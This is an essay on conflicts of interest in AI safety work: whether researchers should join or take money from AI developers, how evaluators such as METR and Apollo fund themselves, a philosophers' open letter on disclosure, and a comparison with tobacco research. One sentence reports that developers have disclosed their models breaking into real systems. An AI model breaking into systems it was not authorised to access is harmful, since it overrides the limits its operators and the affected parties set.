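In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) tells people who work for leading developers to quit. Elmore thinks that those who hope to influence a company from inside are deluding themselves, and that money and prestige make it hard to leave. Because the argument is about how the job will change people, it could apply even to someone who starts with excellent motives.

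Defenders reply that a safety-minded person who turns down a job will leave it to someone who cares less. One of Ellen's readers added that people in an organisation come to share beliefs, so a few employees who keep saying that the technology could kill everyone may gradually persuade the rest. This goes beyond the usual no-difference argument by giving a reason why the replacement would do worse. But one worried newcomer among a thousand optimists seems more likely to adopt their views than to change them.

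The evidence on whether working for an AI developer corrupts researchers is mostly anecdotal. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, left in 2024, and then helped to found AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of AI developers. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brundage learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules". So not everyone who takes such a job is corrupted by it, or at least the corruption can wear off. But Brundage left. People whose views shifted until they were comfortable would probably still be there, and might not know that their views had changed.

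A grant gives the company much less opportunity to change the researcher than a job does. The grant-holder keeps their colleagues, chooses the daily work and usually has no shares in the company. An employee's manager can move them to a commercial project, and Ellen points out that they must then obey or risk being fired. Shares may matter most, because a safety employee who holds stock worth several years' salary loses money if their research delays a product, whereas a professor's grant mostly buys equipment and other people's time.

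*The moral critic of the AI industry*, a profile of Elmore, reports that Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought there was a significant chance that the technology such companies were building would destroy humanity's future. Elmore's one-word public response was "Sellout". Bernard Williams's George would have understood the objection, since Carlsmith was joining an enterprise he considered extremely dangerous. SecureBio's Detection team is in a morally different position because it is using a foundation's money to look for viruses and is not helping to build AI models.

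Critics of working at AI companies don't always distinguish between roles. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a 2023 post to the effective altruism movement, asks readers not to condemn people who do safety work at these companies. One reader replied that a company can easily call a job "AI safety" when its main effect is to make the product more profitable. A company could mislabel grants in the same way. A useful check is whether the company would have had to pay for the work anyway to sell its model. If so, the researcher is a supplier and should probably charge accordingly.

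### What evaluators refuse

Organisations that examine AI developers have adopted quite different rules about their money.

| Organisation | What it accepts | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of developers' models | Developers' money and their employees' donations |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees for evaluations | Other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| SecureBio | The costs of some evaluations, and the foundation's grant to Detection | Payment that depends on results |
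| AI Now Institute | Grants from foundations | All corporate donations |
| IAPS | Money from non-profits and individuals | Money from for-profit organisations |

METR says it relies on donations because independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it pursue the most promising questions. The second reason would apply even if evaluators never slanted their results, because a company that pays for evaluations decides which ones happen.

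METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that the organization would take donations from developers' employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the money made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now states that it can't accept donations from developers' employees at all. This could cost METR a lot of money now that Anthropic has gone public. The rule also doesn't cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, whose founder invested in Anthropic, and a large shareholder has as much reason as an employee to want a favorable evaluation.

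Unlike METR, AVERI accepts money from AI developers' employees. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists no leading developer among the funders, but several are current or former non-executive employees of one. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, and a rule that treats every employee as the company's agent will turn away some of the company's best-informed critics. AVERI also needs METR's rule less because it mainly studies how audits should work and doesn't plan to conduct them as a business.

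Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a third approach, borrowed from accounting. Apollo thinks that evaluators deserve fair pay and that evaluation should grow into a normal industry, so it charges developers for its work. It refuses grants from them and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. A fee has an advantage over a grant because both sides know what the money is for and the company can't claim to have been generous. But an evaluator with three big clients has a strong financial reason not to offend any of them, whatever the contract allows.

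The policy institutes have simpler rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, takes no corporate money because it aims to hold the technology industry to account. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) takes no money from for-profit organisations, or from anyone else whose money might compromise its intellectual independence. Neither needs a developer's unreleased model to write about regulation, so they lose less by refusing than an evaluator would.

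Rules that mention only companies don't settle the SecureBio case. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, so its money would pass the first half of IAPS's rule. Apollo's ban on grants from organisations it evaluates might not cover the foundation either, because Apollo would be evaluating the company. A better rule would depend on whether the funder loses money when the evaluator publishes bad news. The foundation stands to lose more than most OpenAI employees do.

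### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026 an argument about ties to industry broke out among philosophers. Cailin O'Connor, one of the organisers of an open letter on the subject, says in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) that there has been "much, much more connection" between philosophy and industry in the last five years. Technology companies now pay for fellowships, research centres and consulting, especially on the ethics of AI.

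O'Connor and Craig Callender, both philosophers of science, wrote the letter. The extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* asks all philosophy journals to require authors to disclose interests that could reasonably seem relevant to their work. These include jobs, grants, investments, unpaid consulting, access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. About 170 people had signed the letter when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*.

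Those reasons come largely from the case of tobacco. O'Connor and Callender argue that companies can skew research while following the normal rules of academic life, by funding work on questions that suit them. For example, a soft drinks company can fund good research on exercise, and a social media company can fund good research on why users spread misinformation. Medicine responded to such tactics with disclosure rules and a public register of gifts to doctors, while philosophy did almost nothing.

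Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure. But O'Connor and Callender had called disclosure a first step and "likely not the last", and Greco asked whether the later steps would include refusing industry money or declining to review industry-funded papers. Callender replied that they were asking only for transparency. He thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases, such as public health and tobacco, but sees many options in between, such as the University of California's special review of tobacco grants.

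Victor Kumar, another philosopher, then asked Callender whether big AI companies were less harmful than big tobacco or oil companies, and if not, why philosophers shouldn't cut ties with them too. Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, develops the challenge, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The letter places AI companies in a line of industries that have corrupted research, such as tobacco.
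2. Nobody thinks that a scientist who misleads the public for a tobacco company should merely add a disclosure to the endnotes. We want them to stop.
3. Many of those who signed probably think that AI is about as harmful as tobacco.
4. So their own premises point towards getting rid of industry-funded work, and disclosure may be only the beginning.

Kumar supports disclosure and calls the letter sober and reasonable, but he fears others might use it to ban submissions or shun colleagues who have declared an interest.

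An industry can resemble tobacco in how it influences research or in how much harm it does, and the argument fails to separate the two. O'Connor and Callender's main comparison is about influence, and they say that drug and sugar companies use much the same methods. Few people conclude that medical journals should reject every trial paid for by a drug company. An argument for a ban needs a further premise about harm or misconduct, which the letter's call for disclosure doesn't require. Callender could have answered Kumar this way, but he didn't reply in that discussion to the question about relative harm.

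Kumar's fear has some basis, however. The letter says that journals may wish to do more than require disclosure. Callender gives the University of California's review as an example of a moderate measure, but after the university introduced it, its campuses reported no new applications to tobacco companies. The review may not have been the cause, but the example supports the worry that careful procedures can work like bans.

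Kumar also argues that industry money is a minor problem in philosophy because most work on the ethics of AI is already hostile to it. Journals prefer criticism, grants go to people who find ethical problems, and academics have their own grievances, such as students who hand in AI-generated essays. A few enthusiasts with industry funding would make the field a little less lopsided. Kumar thinks the Mellon Foundation, which prioritizes social justice in all its grants, has far more influence on the humanities than Google does. He takes no money from AI companies, and discloses that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund the essay.

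Callender answered that the tobacco companies didn't need a majority either. Public and charitable money paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer. A handful of scientists did great damage by casting doubt on climate change, because companies could quote them to legislators. Simulations by Weatherall and colleagues support this, since the propagandist in them could mislead policy makers with a small selection of genuine results. Kumar replied that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than industry money does, and in the opposite direction.

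Both could be right. A field can be too hostile to AI overall and still produce a few industry-funded papers that have too much influence in a parliament. The two biases don't cancel out, because they usually concern different questions. A hundred papers on biased algorithms don't correct one misleading paper on whether people can live well without work. If Mellon's influence is as strong as Kumar says, that is a reason to disclose Mellon grants too. Kumar agrees that disclosure should cover every outside funder.

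Deciding exactly what to disclose is harder. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, asked whether he would have to report every conference that had paid his travel costs, and doubted he could find out who had sponsored 20 years of conferences. Kumar thinks disclosing close relationships with employees goes too far. In AI safety it may not, because funders and developers' staff belong to the same small social circles. Open Philanthropy disclosed its director's engagement alongside its grant to OpenAI, and readers had good reason to want to know about it.

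### Is AI like tobacco?

The comparison with tobacco also matters for safety researchers, because a university that bans tobacco money will eventually have to explain why it accepts money from OpenAI.

AI is useful in a way that cigarettes are not. SecureBio itself uses an AI system to analyse possible signs of an outbreak. If everyone gave up smoking, the world would lose little apart from a pleasure, so tobacco researchers can reasonably want the industry to disappear, and refusing its money fits that aim. Most AI safety researchers want AI to exist in a safer form. Those who want companies to stop building more powerful models have a better reason to refuse developers' money, because a grant would tie them to something they are trying to end. But AI's benefits don't make a catastrophe less likely, and they give a company more to lose if researchers find that its model is unsafe.

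AI developers also admit more about the dangers of their products than cigarette companies did. The tobacco companies spent decades disputing that smoking caused disease, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their models broke into real systems. A company that says its technology is dangerous has less reason to pay scientists to deny it. But it still has a strong reason to dispute that its next model is too dangerous to release, which is what an evaluator has to judge. Admitting the danger may even be good for business. Kumar suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk partly because it makes their technology look powerful enough to change world history. Honesty about the danger also doesn't excuse carrying on, because someone who knows that an activity might kill people has less of an excuse for continuing than someone who doesn't.

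AI safety research differs from tobacco research most in who needs it. Smokers can avoid most of the danger by stopping, but people can't protect themselves from an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI system by declining to use a chatbot. They need someone to do the research, so refusing the money does more harm than it does in tobacco. Developers need much of the research too, because customers won't pay for a model that ignores instructions. Where the public and the company want the same result, there is little reason to expect bias, but it is fair to ask why the company isn't paying the full cost.

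The need for access further weakens the comparison with tobacco research. Tobacco researchers who cut all ties with the industry could still buy cigarettes to test, but an AI evaluator who did the same would have no way to test an unreleased model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later evaluation for which OpenAI supplied a version of the model that had not learned to refuse requests. Testing that version showed what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. The need for access is not by itself a reason to take money, however, because METR has shown that an evaluator can accept access without accepting a fee.

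The case for banning AI developers' money is therefore weaker than the case for banning tobacco money. The history of tobacco is more useful as a guide to how a company can steer a field by choosing which topics and researchers to fund. AI developers are well placed to do this, whether or not they intend to.

### Three searches for other money

The exhaustion test gives different results for different kinds of safety research. As with the study of scarred lungs, a researcher who already has a developer's offer should apply to another funder if the chance of success is greater than the cost of applying divided by the harm that the other funding would avoid. The figures are again invented.

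| Project | Harm from taking the developer's money | Cost of one more application | Keep looking if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the developer's model | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Basic theory | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Defences against pandemics | 20 | 10 | 50% |

Developer money does the most harm when it funds evaluation, because the developer badly wants a particular answer and readers will distrust a favourable one. Evaluators should look hard for other money, even when the odds are poor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. But other money exists. METR runs on donations, and Epoch AI's *Support us* records that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch, a non-profit that measures AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026. That would pay for 45 evaluations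 if each cost $500,000. Coefficient has links to Anthropic, so its money would be more independent for testing OpenAI's models than for testing Anthropic's.

Evaluators have to look for other funders in advance. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, and no charity decides on a grant application that quickly. An evaluator who waits until the model arrives can always truthfully say that only the developer could pay in time. The test should therefore apply to the organisation's annual budget, not to each evaluation. Governments could make this easier by requiring developers to provide access without deciding who gets paid. Kahn reports that developers of the riskiest models are already supposed to give outside evaluators free access under the European Union's code of practice.

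Basic theory is nearly the reverse. A mathematician who studies when an AI system will keep the goals it learned in training needs a salary but not access to an unreleased model, so any funder could pay and the developer's money is seldom necessary. But taking it does little harm if the mathematician is free to publish, because the company rarely cares how a proof turns out. Other grants can be hard to win. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applicants in its first round, far below the 33% success rate that would justify another application in this example, and even there, some of the money came from developers.

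So a theorist can reasonably apply to one or two likely funders before accepting the developer's grant. When independent money is scarce, this also leaves more of it for evaluators, who need it more. The main danger is that a developer will fund only the kinds of theory that suit its approach to building AI. One theorist's refusal wouldn't prevent that, but routing the grant through an independent committee might.

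SecureBio's detection work is the most urgent of the three, which is why the table shows a higher cost for another application. SecureBio had other possible funders. Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million in general support in November 2024, according to its grant page, and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* lists another $3.43 million for detection in February 2025. With an earlier $570,000, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — Pathogen Early Warning Project*, the total is $8 million, less than half of the OpenAI Foundation's grant. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* invites applications for better methods of this kind. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to spend up to $100 million a year on a national system, but this is only a proposal and doesn't fund any sequencing.

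SecureBio has not published a list of the funders it approached for this project, so outsiders can't tell whether it would pass the strict version of the test. It would probably pass the reasonable version. Its laboratory had been partly idle for lack of money, which suggests that existing funders weren't willing or able to pay for everything it could do. The work was urgent and the risk of bias was small, so it would have been hard to justify spending a year looking for $17.2 million from a funder with less of a conflict of interest while people could catch the virus.

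The search for other funders will matter more when the money runs out. The grant covers a year's work, and SecureBio hopes the results will show governments and philanthropists what a larger system would cost. If none of them provides funding, Detection will have to ask the OpenAI Foundation for a renewal, perhaps in the same month that the AI team is deciding what to say about OpenAI's next model. SecureBio can reduce that pressure by applying elsewhere before the grant ends.
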